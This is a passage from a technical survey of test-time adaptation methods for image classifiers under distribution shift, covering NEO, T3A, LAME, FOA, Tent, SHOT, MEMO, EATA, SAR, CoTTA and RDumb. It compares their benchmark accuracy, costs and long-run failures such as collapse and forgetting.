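Subtracting the mean makes sense only if the source features were centred at zero. Murphy and colleagues justify this assumption with neural collapse, a pattern that appears when training continues long after the training error has nearly vanished. The features of each class gather tightly around their class mean, the class means lie at equal distances and angles from one another, and the last layer's weight vectors align with the class means. In a simplified model of training with balanced classes, cross-entropy loss (the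 usual loss for classifiers) and a penalty on large weights, the overall mean of the features is exactly zero. The mean of the shifted features then equals the average shift, and subtracting it requires no source data.

Real networks fit this description only roughly. One measure of the spread within classes, which would be zero under full collapse, was 0.51 for ViT-Base, a transformer with 86 million weights. Recentring still worked much as predicted. Under Gaussian noise, the average cosine similarity between the features of a clean image and those of its noisy copy was −0.44, where 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite. Subtracting the true average shift, which requires the clean images, raised the similarity to 0.51. Subtracting the mean of the noisy features instead raised it to 0.49.

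NEO increased ViT-Base's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 55.6% to 59.2%. This was measured over 512 images per corruption, processed in batches of 64, although the abstract describes it as the result of adapting on one batch of 64. A separate test showed that adapting on images after the first 64 added little accuracy. The average gain depends heavily on one corruption, reduced contrast, where accuracy rose from 32.6% to 58.2%. The gain averaged 2.0 percentage points over the other 14 corruptions.

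Adapting on a single image improved accuracy on other images by 1.5 points. That image would not benefit if it were the whole first batch, because m would equal its features and subtracting m would leave only zeros.

After adapting with NEO on 50 images of one class, the model was over 3 points more accurate on the other 999 classes. Neural collapse may explain this, because if all class means lie at equal angles, subtracting one of them changes the scores of all the other classes equally and preserves their ranking. But the subtraction also removes the part of the features that identifies the class used to adapt, and the test did not include images of that class. After a long run of images from one class, the model could therefore still misclassify them.

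Correcting only the final features is less effective in networks with batch normalisation. On ResNet-50, NEO raised accuracy from 23.7% to 25.7%, while a version that updated the batch-normalisation layers reached 31.5%. NEO did better than that version on the noise corruptions. With Gaussian noise, NEO raised accuracy from 21.0% to 23.1%, while the batch-normalisation version reduced it to 13.9%.

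### T3A and LAME: correcting prototypes and outputs

NEO moves all features by the same amount, whereas T3A adjusts each class separately. It replaces the last layer's weights with prototypes, which are average feature vectors, one per class. Each class starts with a single stored vector, the last layer's own weight vector for that class. When an input arrives, T3A adds its features to the store of the class that the model predicts. It keeps only the most confident examples, meaning those with the lowest entropy,

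H = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

which is near zero when almost all the probability lies on one class. T3A then averages the stored vectors of each class and assigns the input to the class whose prototype matches its features best. If most confident predictions are right, the prototypes follow the shifted features.

With many classes, this takes a lot of data. In Murphy and colleagues' test, 512 images could supply new examples for at most 512 of the 1,000 classes, and T3A scored 55.2%, slightly below the frozen model. With 50,000 images per corruption, T3A scored 56.9% in Niu and colleagues' test, against 55.5% for their frozen ViT-Base. But the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy, grew from 10.5% to 26.8%. That would matter if someone used the confidence to decide which predictions to check.

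*Backpropagation-Free Test-Time Adaptation via Probabilistic Gaussian Alignment* (2025) also stores confident test inputs, but uses them to estimate how each class's features are distributed. It then calculates predictions directly from a formula and can process inputs one at a time.

LAME does not touch the network at all. Boudiaf, Mueller and colleagues (2022), in *Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation*, proposed it as a deliberately conservative method, after finding that existing ones sometimes failed catastrophically when their settings had been chosen for a different scenario. It adjusts the output probabilities of a batch so that images with similar features receive similar labels, while keeping each image close to its original prediction. In each round it computes

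zᵢ(c) ∝ qᵢ(c) · exp(Σⱼ wᵢⱼ zⱼ(c))

and rescales the results to add up to one. Here qᵢ(c) is the network's probability of class c for image i, zᵢ(c) is the corrected probability, which starts equal to qᵢ(c), and wᵢⱼ measures how similar the features of images i and j are. The rounds end when the quantity being minimised hardly changes any more, as *In Search of Lost Online Test-time Adaptation* (2023) describes.

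Suppose the network gives an image a 45% probability of showing a cat and 55% of showing a dog. Two other images in the batch have very similar features (w = 1 for each), and the network gives each a 90% probability of showing a cat. The cat term becomes 0.45 · exp(1.8) = 2.72 and the dog term 0.55 · exp(0.2) = 0.67, so after one round the image has an 80% probability of showing a cat.

This smoothing helps if similar images in a batch usually belong to the same class. In a random batch of 64 images from 1,000 equally common classes, only about two of the 2,016 possible pairs share a class, so most of the smoothing links images that should have different labels. In Niu and colleagues' randomly ordered test, LAME lowered ViT-Base's accuracy from 55.5% to 54.1%, and from 32.6% to 24.7% on images with reduced contrast. They note that LAME is meant for streams in which the mix of classes has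 shifted. A run of images from one class therefore suits LAME, although it makes batch normalisation less reliable. With a batch of one, the image has no neighbours, so LAME leaves the output unchanged.

### Searching with forward passes only

The methods so far compute a correction directly. FOA, introduced by Niu and colleagues, instead tries out many candidate corrections and keeps the ones that work best by a label-free score. It inserts three extra vectors, called a prompt, in front of a ViT's patch vectors. For ViT-Base the prompt has 2,304 numbers, few enough for a search that would fail on millions of weights. For each batch, FOA takes these steps:

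1. Draw 28 candidate prompts from a normal distribution.
2. Run the batch through the network once with each candidate.
3. Score each candidate by the entropy of the predictions plus the distance between the batch's feature statistics and stored source statistics, summed over all layers.
4. Move and reshape the normal distribution towards the better candidates, using an algorithm called CMA-ES.
5. Output the predictions made with the best candidate.

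The source statistics can come from as few as 32 unlabelled images. FOA also moves the final features towards the source mean, much as NEO does, but it measures that mean instead of assuming it is zero.

With no backward pass to prepare for, the device need not store intermediate results, so FOA uses little more memory than the frozen model. It pays for this with extra forward passes. Niu and colleagues report these results for ViT-Base at the highest severity of ImageNet-C:

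| Method | Forward passes per image | Backward passes per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 1 | 0 | 55.5% |
| Shifting the final features only | 1 | 0 | 59.1% |
| Tent | 1 | 1 | 59.6% |
| FOA, 2 candidates | 2 | 0 | 59.6% |
| FOA, 6 candidates | 6 | 0 | 62.7% |
| FOA, 28 candidates | 28 | 0 | 66.3% |

Shifting the final features gives a third of FOA's full gain without an extra pass. The choice of score matters even more than the number of candidates. When the search minimised entropy alone, accuracy fell to 44.9%, below that of the frozen model. Accuracy reached 70.5% when gradient descent optimised FOA's score by adjusting the scales and offsets that Tent updates. FOA's lead over Tent therefore comes from a better objective rather than from avoiding gradients.

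The search works less well on convolutional networks, where a prompt added to the image has only a local effect. On images with Gaussian noise, FOA reached 22.6% accuracy with ResNet-50, while recomputing batch normalisation reached 16.0% and Tent reached 29.4%.

Later methods make the search more efficient. Wang and Wang (2026), in *FOZO*, estimate the gradient of the score from pairs of forward passes. They add a small random change εZ to the prompt P, subtract the same change, and compare the two scores:

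g = [L(P + εZ) − L(P − εZ)] / (2ε) · Z

Averaging g over several random changes Z gives a direction for an ordinary gradient step. The step ε starts large, to search widely, and shrinks as the prompt stabilises. In a test on successive corruptions, FOZO reached 59.5% with 26 forward passes per batch, against 58.1% for FOA with 28. The same technique can update weights without a backward pass, so a "gradient-free" method does not always keep the weights fixed. ZOA, for example, uses it to update normalisation layers.

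*Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Latent Subspace Coefficients Search* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces ELaTTA, which avoids repeating the full forward pass. Before release, the developer finds the 16 directions in which the final features of source images vary most. In use, the network computes an image's features once. CMA-ES then searches for 16 coefficients, one for each direction, that minimise the entropy of the prediction. It tries 96 sets of coefficients, running only the last layer for each.

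When each image had to be handled on its own, ELaTTA raised ViT-Base's accuracy from 55.0% to 57.8%, while FOA, which needs a batch to estimate feature statistics, lowered it to 54.4%. With batches of 64, FOA reached 61.6% and ELaTTA 59.5%. ELaTTA cannot correct features inside the network or move them outside its 16 directions. When 16 random directions replaced the source directions, its accuracy on single images was only 49.2%.

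A longer search can also make ELaTTA worse. Accuracy peaked after eight rounds of 12 candidates, and after ten rounds it had fallen below the frozen model's. Luo and colleagues used labels to compare the direction that lowers entropy with the direction that lowers the true classification loss, and found that the two diverged more and more as the search continued past the point of peak accuracy.

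## Adapting weights with a label-free training signal

ELaTTA's longer searches failed because predictions with lower entropy stopped being more accurate. Entropy is one example of a proxy loss, a quantity that a system can compute without labels and tries to lower in the hope of reducing the true error. The methods in this section change a network's weights by gradient descent on a proxy loss. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists several sources for such a loss: the confidence of the model's predictions, their agreement across altered copies of an input, a second task such as reconstructing hidden parts of the input, and pseudo-labels, which are the model's own predictions used as if they were correct.

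### When a lower proxy loss means a lower true loss

Let L be the true loss, which depends on the correct label, and Lₚ the proxy loss. After a small gradient step on the proxy, the true loss is approximately

L(θ − η∇Lₚ) ≈ L(θ) − η(∇L · ∇Lₚ)

The dot product ∇L · ∇Lₚ multiplies the gradients of the true loss and the proxy loss weight by weight and adds up the results. A small gradient step on the proxy loss lowers the true loss if the product is positive, meaning the gradients are less than 90° apart, and raises it if the product is negative. Both gradients change as the weights move, so training on the proxy can lower the true loss for a few steps and raise it later.

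Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, proved that under this condition, one small enough step always helps if the true loss is a smooth, convex function of the weights. Because a neural network's loss is not convex, they also tested the relationship on 75 corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The correlation between the average gradient product on each version and the reduction in error was 0.93 when the network adapted to each image separately and 0.89 when it kept its updates from one image to the next. Calculating ∇L requires labels, so a deployed system cannot check the condition on its own inputs.

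### Test-time training with a second task

Sun and colleagues' method, test-time training, uses a network with a shared encoder and two branches. One branch predicts the class, which is the main task. The other predicts whether software has turned the image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, a task whose correct answer is always known. Before release, the developer trains both branches together on the source data by minimising

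L(x, y; θₑ, θₘ) + Lₚ(x; θₑ, θᵣ)

where θₑ are the weights of the encoder, θₘ those of the class branch and θᵣ those of the rotation branch. In use, the system does the following for each image:

1. Make a batch of randomly cropped and flipped copies of the image, and rotate them.
2. Take ten gradient steps on the rotation loss, changing the encoder.
3. Classify the image with the changed encoder and the original class branch.
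4. Restore the original encoder.

The online version takes one step per image and keeps the result.

The method requires the original training to use the labelled source data, an architecture with two branches, and a second task chosen before anyone knows what the shift will be. Sun and colleagues also replaced batch normalisation with group normalisation, because copies of a single image give poor batch statistics.

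Joint training improves the model even without adaptation, so a fair baseline is the jointly trained model with its weights frozen. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of photographs collected in the same way as CIFAR-10, an ordinary network misclassified 17.4% of images. Joint training lowered the error rate to 16.7%, and test-time training lowered it further to 15.9%, so almost half of the gain came before deployment.

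In the original experiments, the online version of test-time training had a lower error than a domain-adaptation method on 13 of 15 corruptions at the highest severity of CIFAR-10-C, although the other method had all the test images in advance. Test-time training did less well when Wang and colleagues later compared several methods on the same benchmark. Its error was 17.5%, about the same as that from recomputing the normalisation statistics (17.3%), which needs no special training. Tent's error was 14.3%.

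Predicting rotation also works better on some images than others. Sun and colleagues found no gain on video frames of airplanes. Many of these frames had black margins that revealed the rotation, so the encoder could predict it without learning anything about the objects. A plane in an empty sky can look natural at any angle, and training on rotations that are impossible to predict can push the encoder's weights in a useless direction.

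Some later methods train the network to benefit from the update. According to Xiao and Snoek, Tailoring trains the model to do well on the main task after a label-free update, and MT3 does the same for adaptation to a single image. This encourages the label-free and main-task gradients to point in similar directions on the training data, but their directions may still differ after a shift.

### Reconstructing masked images

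*Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders* (Gandelsman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) replaced rotation prediction with a more general task. The system cuts an image into patches, hides 75% of them at random, and trains the network to fill in the missing pixels. The proxy loss is the mean squared difference between the reconstructed and actual pixels. For each new image, the system takes 20 gradient steps, each on 128 copies with different patches hidden. It then classifies the complete image and restores the original weights.

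This version also constrains how the developer trains the classifier. Training the encoder for classification makes it rely on features that the reconstruction steps then destroy. Gandelsman and colleagues therefore kept a large encoder trained only for reconstruction and trained a separate classifier, with 86 million weights, on its fixed features. Before adaptation, this arrangement averaged 32.1% accuracy at the highest severity of ImageNet-C, compared with 34.5% when the encoder was also trained for classification. Adaptation raised the separate classifier's accuracy to 43.3%, with gains on all 15 corruptions. It also helped on classes that people usually photograph from above, such as frogs and lizards, where rotation prediction had reduced accuracy.

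However, 43.3% is well below the 55.5% that Niu and colleagues reported for a smaller frozen transformer, ViT-Base, in their tests of FOA. The two networks were trained differently. Gandelsman and colleagues left changes of brightness, contrast and colour out of their training because these resemble the test corruptions. Their experiment therefore shows that reconstruction can help a model that was not trained to handle such corruptions, but not that it works better than training the model well beforehand.

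They also criticised the gradient-based explanation because it does not explain why a given second task should have a gradient that agrees with the main one. Their alternative explanation is a trade-off between bias and variance. A frozen model is biased towards the source data, while a model trained only on one new image would be far too variable. Starting from the trained weights and taking a limited number of steps is a compromise between the two. For a simple linear model whose inputs undergo an unknown rotation, they proved that giving the new input some weight is better on average than giving it none. The proof does not show how to choose that weight without labels.

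Reconstruction is still used for video, where neighbouring frames give the model more to learn from. *Test-Time Training on Video Streams* (2023) updates the model on each frame with the same masked reconstruction task. *Forget, Anticipate and Adapt* (2026) instead trains the model to predict the next frame.

### Tent: making predictions more confident

Tent needs no second task and no special training. Its proxy loss is the entropy H of the model's own predictions, the same measure that T3A uses to rank its stored examples, averaged over a batch. Wang and colleagues chose entropy because more confident predictions are more often correct, and because stronger corruption tends to raise both entropy and error. Tent discards the stored source statistics and then does the following for each batch:

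1. Run the forward pass, normalising each layer with the mean and standard deviation of the current batch.
2. Output the predictions.
3. Calculate the average entropy of those predictions.
4. Run the backward pass and change each scale and offset: γ ← γ − η ∂H/∂γ and β ← β − η ∂H/∂β.
5. Keep the new values for the next batch.

All other weights stay fixed. Wang and colleagues found that updating every weight never improved on the frozen model, and that updating only the last layer helped at first but then did harm.

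A model with two classes shows what one entropy step does. Let s be the score of class 1 minus the score of class 2, so that the probability of class 1 is p = 1/(1 + exp(−s)). A prediction of p = 0.7 corresponds to s = 0.85 and has an entropy of 0.61. The gradient of the entropy with respect to s is

dH/ds = −s · p(1 − p) = −0.85 × 0.7 × 0.3 = −0.18

A gradient step of size 1 therefore increases s to 1.03 and p to about 0.74, whichever class is correct:

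| | Before the step | After the step |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of class 1 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Entropy | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| True loss if class 1 is correct | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| True loss if class 2 is correct | 1.20 | 1.33 |

The gradient of the true loss is −0.3 if class 1 is correct and +0.7 if class 2 is correct. It has the same sign as the entropy gradient only in the first case. If the model is right on 70% of such inputs, the average true gradient is 0.7 × (−0.3) + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0. A well-calibrated model therefore does not reduce its true loss on average by becoming more confident in this way.

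The step also leaves the predicted class unchanged. Tent can correct mistakes only because all images share the same scales and offsets. Suppose the network adds the same adjustable offset to s for two images. Image A has s = 0.3, a weak prediction of class 1, and image B has s = −1.5, a stronger prediction of class 2. Image B has the larger effect on the gradient of their total entropy, so a step of size 1 lowers both values of s by 0.15. A second step lowers them by another 0.19, which makes A's value negative and changes its prediction to class 2. This corrects an error if fog had pushed both images towards class 1 and A belongs to class 2, but it creates an error if A belongs to class 1.

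On ImageNet-C, averaged over all severities, a frozen ResNet-50 has an error of about 60.8%. Recomputing the normalisation statistics alone lowered this to 49.9%, and Tent reached an online error of 44.0%, the lowest at the time. Roughly two thirds of Tent's gain therefore came from the statistics and one third from the entropy steps. Wang and colleagues found that new statistics make the features of noisy images more like those of clean images, while Tent moves them further from the clean features but closer to those of a network adapted with the correct labels.

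However, changes in entropy were only weakly correlated with changes in the true loss on CIFAR-100-C, with a rank correlation of 0.22. Tent also did not improve results on CIFAR-10.1 or ImageNet-v2, where the shift is subtle and no single corruption affects all the images.

Later tests showed that Tent depends on accumulating small updates from many similar images. In *MEMO*, Zhang, Levine and Finn (2021) measured a mean corruption error of 54.4% for ResNet-50 when Tent kept its updates and 64.7% when it went back to the original weights after every batch of 64. They also found that Tent raised the error of a small robust transformer from 73.9% to 82.1% on ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that common models misclassify for many different reasons.

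### SHOT: confident predictions spread over many classes

Entropy has an obvious flaw as a loss. A model that assigns every image to the same class with complete confidence has an entropy of zero, the lowest possible value. The failure in which an adapting model comes to predict one or a few classes for almost every input is called collapse. SHOT, introduced by Liang, Hu and Feng (2020), in *Do We Really Need to Access the Source Data?*, adds a term that rewards variety:

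L = (1/n) Σ H(pᵢ) − H(p̄)

Here pᵢ is the prediction for image i and p̄ is the average prediction over all n images. The loss, known as information maximisation, is low when each prediction is confident and the average is spread over the classes. With two classes, the loss is 0 if the model confidently calls every image a cat, and −0.69 if it confidently calls half of them cats and half dogs.

The variety term assumes that the classes are about equally common. If 90% of the images show cats, perfect and fully confident predictions give a loss of only −0.33. The model can lower its loss further by classifying some cats as dogs, so this safeguard can cause errors under label shift.

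SHOT freezes the classifier at the end of the network and adapts the encoder that feeds it. It is a source-free method that makes up to 15 passes over a whole collected set, so it can also use the set's overall structure to improve its pseudo-labels. At the start of each pass, it does the following:

1. Calculate a centre for each class by averaging the features of all images, weighted by the predicted probability of that class.
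2. Give each image the label of the class centre closest in direction to its features.
3. Recalculate the centres from these labels and assign the labels once more.

The encoder is then trained to minimise the information-maximisation loss plus an ordinary classification loss on the new labels. Liang and colleagues give the example of an image from class 2 for which the model gives class 1 a probability of 40% and class 2 a probability of 30%. Minimising entropy alone would tend to push this prediction towards class 1. If the image's features lie closer to those of other class 2 images, the label from clustering pushes the prediction towards class 2 instead.

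They tested these parts separately on Office-Home, which contains everyday objects in four visual styles, and on VisDA-C, where the source images are computer renderings and the target images are photographs:

| What the encoder minimises | Accuracy on Office-Home | Accuracy on VisDA-C |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (frozen model) | 60.2% | 46.6% |
| Entropy only | 55.5% | 63.3% |
| Entropy with the variety term | 70.5% | 80.4% |
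| Clustered pseudo-labels only | 68.9% | 80.7% |
| All three | 71.8% | 82.9% |

On Office-Home, training with entropy alone made the model worse than the frozen one. Adding the variety term put it 10 points ahead of the frozen model, and the clustered labels added another 1.3 points. The full method also beat the best earlier result, 67.6%, which came from a method that used the source data.

Wang and colleagues, who developed Tent, later found that SHOT's choice of weights is useful for large shifts even without the rest of SHOT. On VisDA-C, Tent lowered a ResNet-50's error from 56.1% to 45.6%. When they instead used Tent to update every layer except the final classifier, as SHOT does, the error fell to 39.6%. They acknowledged that SHOT can reach lower errors than Tent with more computation and tuning.

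### MEMO: agreement between copies of one image

Tent needs a batch and SHOT needs a whole set, but MEMO works with a single image. It creates several altered copies, for example by combining small rotations and changes of colour, and averages the model's predictions for them:

p̄ = (1/B) Σ p(bᵢ)

where B is the number of copies and p(bᵢ) is the prediction for copy i. It then takes one gradient step on the entropy of this average, H(p̄), changing all the weights. Finally, it classifies the unaltered image and restores the original weights.

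Taking the entropy of the average prediction favours agreement as well as confidence. Suppose the model gives one copy a 90% probability of showing a cat and another copy 10%. Each prediction has an entropy of only 0.33, but their average is 50%, which has the highest possible entropy for two classes, 0.69. MEMO can lower its loss only if its predictions for the copies agree. SHOT instead raises the entropy of its average prediction, because its images should belong to different classes, while MEMO's copies all show the same object.

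In the original tests, MEMO lowered ResNet-50's mean corruption error on ImageNet-C from 76.7% to 69.9%. MEMO includes a single-image correction of normalisation statistics, which alone lowers the error to 71.4%, so the gradient step contributed only 1.5 of the 6.8 points. The gradient step contributed much more on the small robust transformer, where the error was 49.4% for the frozen model, 48.0% with corrected statistics and 40.6% with MEMO.

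Agreement between the copies mattered less than confidence. When Zhang and colleagues instead minimised the average entropy of the separate predictions, the transformer's corruption error was 41.2%, almost as low as MEMO's. On ImageNet-A, averaging the predictions for the copies without changing any weights gave an error of 68.9%, slightly lower than MEMO's 69.8%.

MEMO does not need similar inputs, but it also learns nothing from them. Its gain of 6 points in *Back to the Source* was far smaller than online Tent's on a uniform stream. Keeping MEMO's updates from one image to the next is not a simple solution, because the model tended to collapse when this was tried in early experiments.

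### Objectives that replace plain entropy

Recent methods keep the idea of learning from confidence but change what the model can gain by being confident. COME, introduced by Zhang, Bian and colleagues (2024), in *COME*, addresses overconfidence on unreliable inputs. Softmax has to divide the whole probability among the known classes, so Tent pushes even an unrecognisable image towards one of them. COME sets aside part of the total for uncertainty. With α(c) = exp(s(c)) for each of K classes, and S as the sum of all α(c), it calculates

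b(c) = (α(c) − 1)/S, u = K/S

The belief b(c) is the share that supports class c, and u is the uncertain share. The beliefs for all classes and u add up to one. For example, α values of 7 and 3 give softmax probabilities of 70% and 30%, and so do values of 2.33 and 1. But u is 0.2 in the first case and 0.6 in the second, because the second pair gives less total support to the classes.

COME minimises the entropy of all these shares, including u, so a confident result can also mean that the input fits no class. But trained networks usually start with a small u, so minimising entropy alone would just increase the largest belief. COME therefore keeps u close to its value in the original model. To do this, it treats the size of the score vector as a constant when calculating the gradient, so the step mainly changes the balance between classes.

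On ImageNet images with heavy snow, Tent's accuracy rose briefly and then collapsed, even when the researchers excluded the least confident images from the updates. With COME, accuracy improved steadily. The largest accuracy gain the paper reports in any setting is 34.5%, which is not typical.

Han, Na and Hwang (2025), in *Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation*, target the solution in which the model gives the same answer for every image. Their method uses a vision transformer's attention scores to find the patches most likely to contain the object, and hides more and more of them in a series of copies. Predictions should become less accurate and less confident as more of the object disappears. For each pair of copies, with i showing more of the object than j, the method combines two losses:

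- A consistency loss trains the model to make its prediction for j more like its prediction for i, which it treats as a fixed target.
- A ranking loss, max(0, H(pᵢ) − H(pⱼ) + m), is positive unless the entropy for i is lower than the entropy for j by at least a margin m.

A collapsed model has the same entropy for every copy, so its ranking loss is m rather than zero. The consistency loss also lowers entropy only indirectly, by passing information from clearer copies to more heavily masked ones, which makes sudden jumps in confidence less likely.

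Han and colleagues compared the objectives by testing a vision transformer on all 15 ImageNet-C corruptions in turn, without resetting its weights. The average error was 55.8% for the frozen model, 51.0% with Tent and 39.2% with ranked entropy minimisation, compared with 35.7% for a supervised version. They note that plain entropy minimisation needs a low learning rate to remain stable, which limits how much the model can adapt. A more stable objective can therefore improve accuracy by allowing larger updates.

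## How adaptation fails over time, and the safeguards

Many of the reported gains come from short tests in which the model is often reset to its original weights before each new corruption. A deployed model may have to run for months, with no signal when conditions change. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) ran several methods on streams of 7.5 million images whose corruptions changed gradually. On the easiest stream, the frozen ResNet-50 classified 34.1% of the images correctly, and Tent only 3.9%.

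### Four failures

A model collapses when its predictions narrow to one or a few classes, which SHOT's variety term guards against. Press and colleagues use "collapse" more broadly, for any model whose accuracy has fallen below the frozen model's, even if it still predicts many classes.

Forgetting is the loss of an ability the original model had. It can happen without collapse. For example, a model adapted to fog may still predict all 1,000 classes but make more mistakes on clear photographs. One measure of forgetting is the negative flip rate, the share of inputs that the original model classifies correctly but the adapted model gets wrong.

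Error accumulation can lead to both. A wrong pseudo-label moves the weights in the wrong direction, and the changed weights produce more wrong pseudo-labels, which later updates train on.

Inputs from unknown classes can harm adaptation even when the model classifies all other inputs correctly. If an animal classifier receives a picture of a bicycle, every available answer is wrong, and an entropy-minimization step makes the model more confident in whichever animal has the highest score.

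### From sorted inputs to collapse

Suppose a wildlife camera uses a ResNet-50 with Tent, and a herd of zebras stands in front of it for an hour. The failures can then follow from one another:

1. Every batch contains only zebras, so the recomputed statistics hide their stripes, as in the earlier example. The model labels some zebras as horses.
2. The entropy step makes these wrong answers more confident. It changes scales and offsets that all images share, so the next batch starts with the same bias and errors accumulate.
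3. The zebras leave and antelopes arrive. The frozen model would have recognised them, but the adapted model calls many of them horses. It has forgotten part of its original task.
4. The wrong labels for antelopes drive further updates. A parked jeep, which belongs to no known class, may add another push towards "horse".
5. Eventually almost every image gets the same confident answer, and the model has collapsed.

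The model is unlikely to recover without help, because the entropy gradient is close to zero when a prediction is confident. In the two-class example of an entropy step, the gradient was −0.18 when the leading class had a probability of 70%. When the scores differ by 10, that probability is 99.995% and the gradient is about −0.0005. Steps along this small gradient still make the prediction more confident.

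*One Pool Is Not Enough* (Tseng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on streams in which neighbouring images tend to share a class. On CIFAR-10-C, the frozen model's error was 43.5%. Recomputing the normalisation statistics raised it to 75.2%, and Tent, which also updates weights, raised it to 86.0%, close to the 90% expected from random guessing. Most of the increase therefore came from recomputing the statistics. On CIFAR-100-C, recomputing them raised the error only from 46.4% to 52.9%, but Tent raised it to 92.8%, so most of the increase there came from the weight updates. LAME, which suits streams with long runs of one class, lowered the error to 39.5% and 40.5% respectively.

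Collapse can also happen when the classes are evenly mixed. In *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) tracked ten classes through a long stream of heavily corrupted images. The adapting model predicted a variety of classes at first. Then the variety dropped abruptly, until the model assigned no images to any of the ten tracked classes.

### Filtering, anchoring and flat minima

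EATA changes only scales and offsets, like Tent, but it chooses which inputs to learn from. It gives each input's entropy loss the weight

w = exp(H₀ − H)

if the entropy H is below a threshold H₀ and the prediction differs enough from the average of earlier predictions. Otherwise the weight is zero. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, H₀ is 2.76. A prediction with an entropy of 0.5 gets a weight of 9.6, one with 2.5 gets 1.3, and one with 3 has no influence. The comparison with earlier predictions keeps a long run of similar images from dominating the updates.

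EATA also anchors the weights to their original values by adding a penalty to the loss:

λ Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)²

θᵢ⁰ is the original value of weight i, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Fᵢ, the Fisher information, estimates how strongly the weight affects the model's predictions, so important weights move less. The device has to store Fᵢ and θᵢ⁰ for each adapted weight. Researchers call the version without this penalty ETA.

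SAR also filters out uncertain inputs, but then looks for a flat minimum, a region where small changes in the weights hardly change the entropy. Its objective is to minimise the highest entropy within a distance ρ of the current weights:

minimise over θ: max H(θ + ε), with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ

SAR calculates a gradient and moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises entropy. It calculates a second gradient there, then returns to the starting point and uses that second gradient to update the weights. This takes roughly twice the compute of an ordinary step. SAR also restores the model's original weights if the average entropy becomes suspiciously low.

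### An averaged teacher and balanced buffers

CoTTA uses two copies of the network. The student learns by gradient steps from the teacher's predictions, and the teacher's weights follow a moving average of the student's:

θₜ ← βθₜ + (1 − β)θₛ

With the usual β of 0.999, one bad update to the student changes the teacher only slightly. The teacher also receives altered copies of the images, so its pseudo-labels depend less on a single view. Finally, CoTTA resets a random 0.1% of the weights to their original values at every step. After 1,000 steps, about 63% of the weights have been reset at least once.

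Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *MoETTA*, measured the work these methods add to a ViT-Base. The passes are averages per image:

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Run time, frozen = 1 | Main extra storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.3 | None |
| EATA | 1.00 | 0.80 | 2.4 | Importance and original value of each adapted weight |
| SAR | 1.99 | 1.75 | 4.4 | Original values of the adapted weights |
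| CoTTA | 1.99 | 1.00 | 8.0 | A teacher and the original network |

EATA skipped a fifth of the backward passes but still took slightly longer than Tent.

NOTE and RoTTA address the order of the stream. They keep a small buffer of recent images, balanced by predicted class, and adapt on the buffer instead of the current batch. During the hour of zebras, the buffer would still hold other animals. NOTE picks images at random within each predicted class. RoTTA also prefers recent images and confident predictions, and removes the image with the highest score

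λₜ / (1 + exp(−a/N)) + λᵤH / log C

where a is the image's age in steps, N the buffer size, H the entropy of its prediction and C the number of classes. With N = 64 and both λ set to 1, a fully confident image that is 64 steps old scores 0.73. A new image with half the maximum entropy scores 1.0, so RoTTA would remove the new one first.

The buffer's balance depends on how accurate the pseudo-labels are. In Tseng and colleagues' comparison, NOTE cut the error on CIFAR-10-C from 43.5% to 31.1% but raised it on CIFAR-100-C from 46.4% to 73.8%, possibly because a small buffer can hold few or no images of each class when there are 100. In *GoTTA be Diverse*, Alhuwaider, Alsaedy and colleagues (2026) reject new images that are too similar to stored ones, because successive video frames can otherwise fill a class's places in the buffer with near-copies of one image. Tseng and colleagues divide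 the buffer into up to five clusters by colour and brightness and draw equally from each. This lowered the error by an average of 2.96 percentage points across three methods and four benchmarks.

### RDumb: start again every 1,000 steps

Press and colleagues asked whether such safeguards work better than periodically resetting the model. Their method, RDumb, uses ETA's filtered entropy loss and restores all the original weights every 1,000 steps, or 64,000 images. It needs a stored copy of the original values of the weights it adapts, but no teacher, buffer or penalty.

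To test it, they built a benchmark called Continuously Changing Corruptions. Each image has two corruptions, one of which fades in while the other fades out. The benchmark holds the frozen ResNet-50's accuracy near 34%, 17% or 2%, so that a fall in accuracy reflects the adaptation rather than harder images. They also used an older stream of 750,000 images, which joins the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions end to end. The table gives ResNet-50's accuracy:

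| Method | Older stream | Long, easy | Long, medium | Long, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 18.0% | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Recomputed statistics only | 31.5% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 15.6% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | 34.0% | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| ETA | 43.8% | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 41.8% | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 46.5% | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

The older stream was too short to show that ETA and CoTTA would collapse. EATA differs from ETA only by adding anchoring, which lowered accuracy by 2 points on the older stream but prevented collapse on the longer ones. Of the earlier methods that change weights, only EATA stayed more accurate than the frozen model on every stream. But when Press and colleagues switched to a vision transformer, EATA scored 38.5% on the medium streams, compared with 42.0% for the frozen model and 50.2% for RDumb.

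Resetting works because ETA adapts quickly and deteriorates slowly. On held-out corruptions, it reached its best accuracy after about 12,500 images, or 200 steps, so most of each 1,000-step cycle is useful. Accuracy was similar with resets every 1,000 steps (46.7%) and every 2,000 (46.4%), but only 42.1% with resets every 125. But resetting does not always help. On the hard streams, RDumb lowered the accuracy of a small Swin transformer from 9.3% to 8.0%.

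### What has improved on fixed resets

Resetting a model on a fixed schedule can happen too late to prevent a collapse, or too early and discard useful learning. Lim and colleagues' method, ASR, therefore resets only when predictions become more concentrated on a few classes than their recent average. It starts with the layers nearest the output, where the researchers expect damage from wrong labels to appear first, and resets more layers when the concentration is greater. It also pulls important weights back towards values that worked earlier in the stream.

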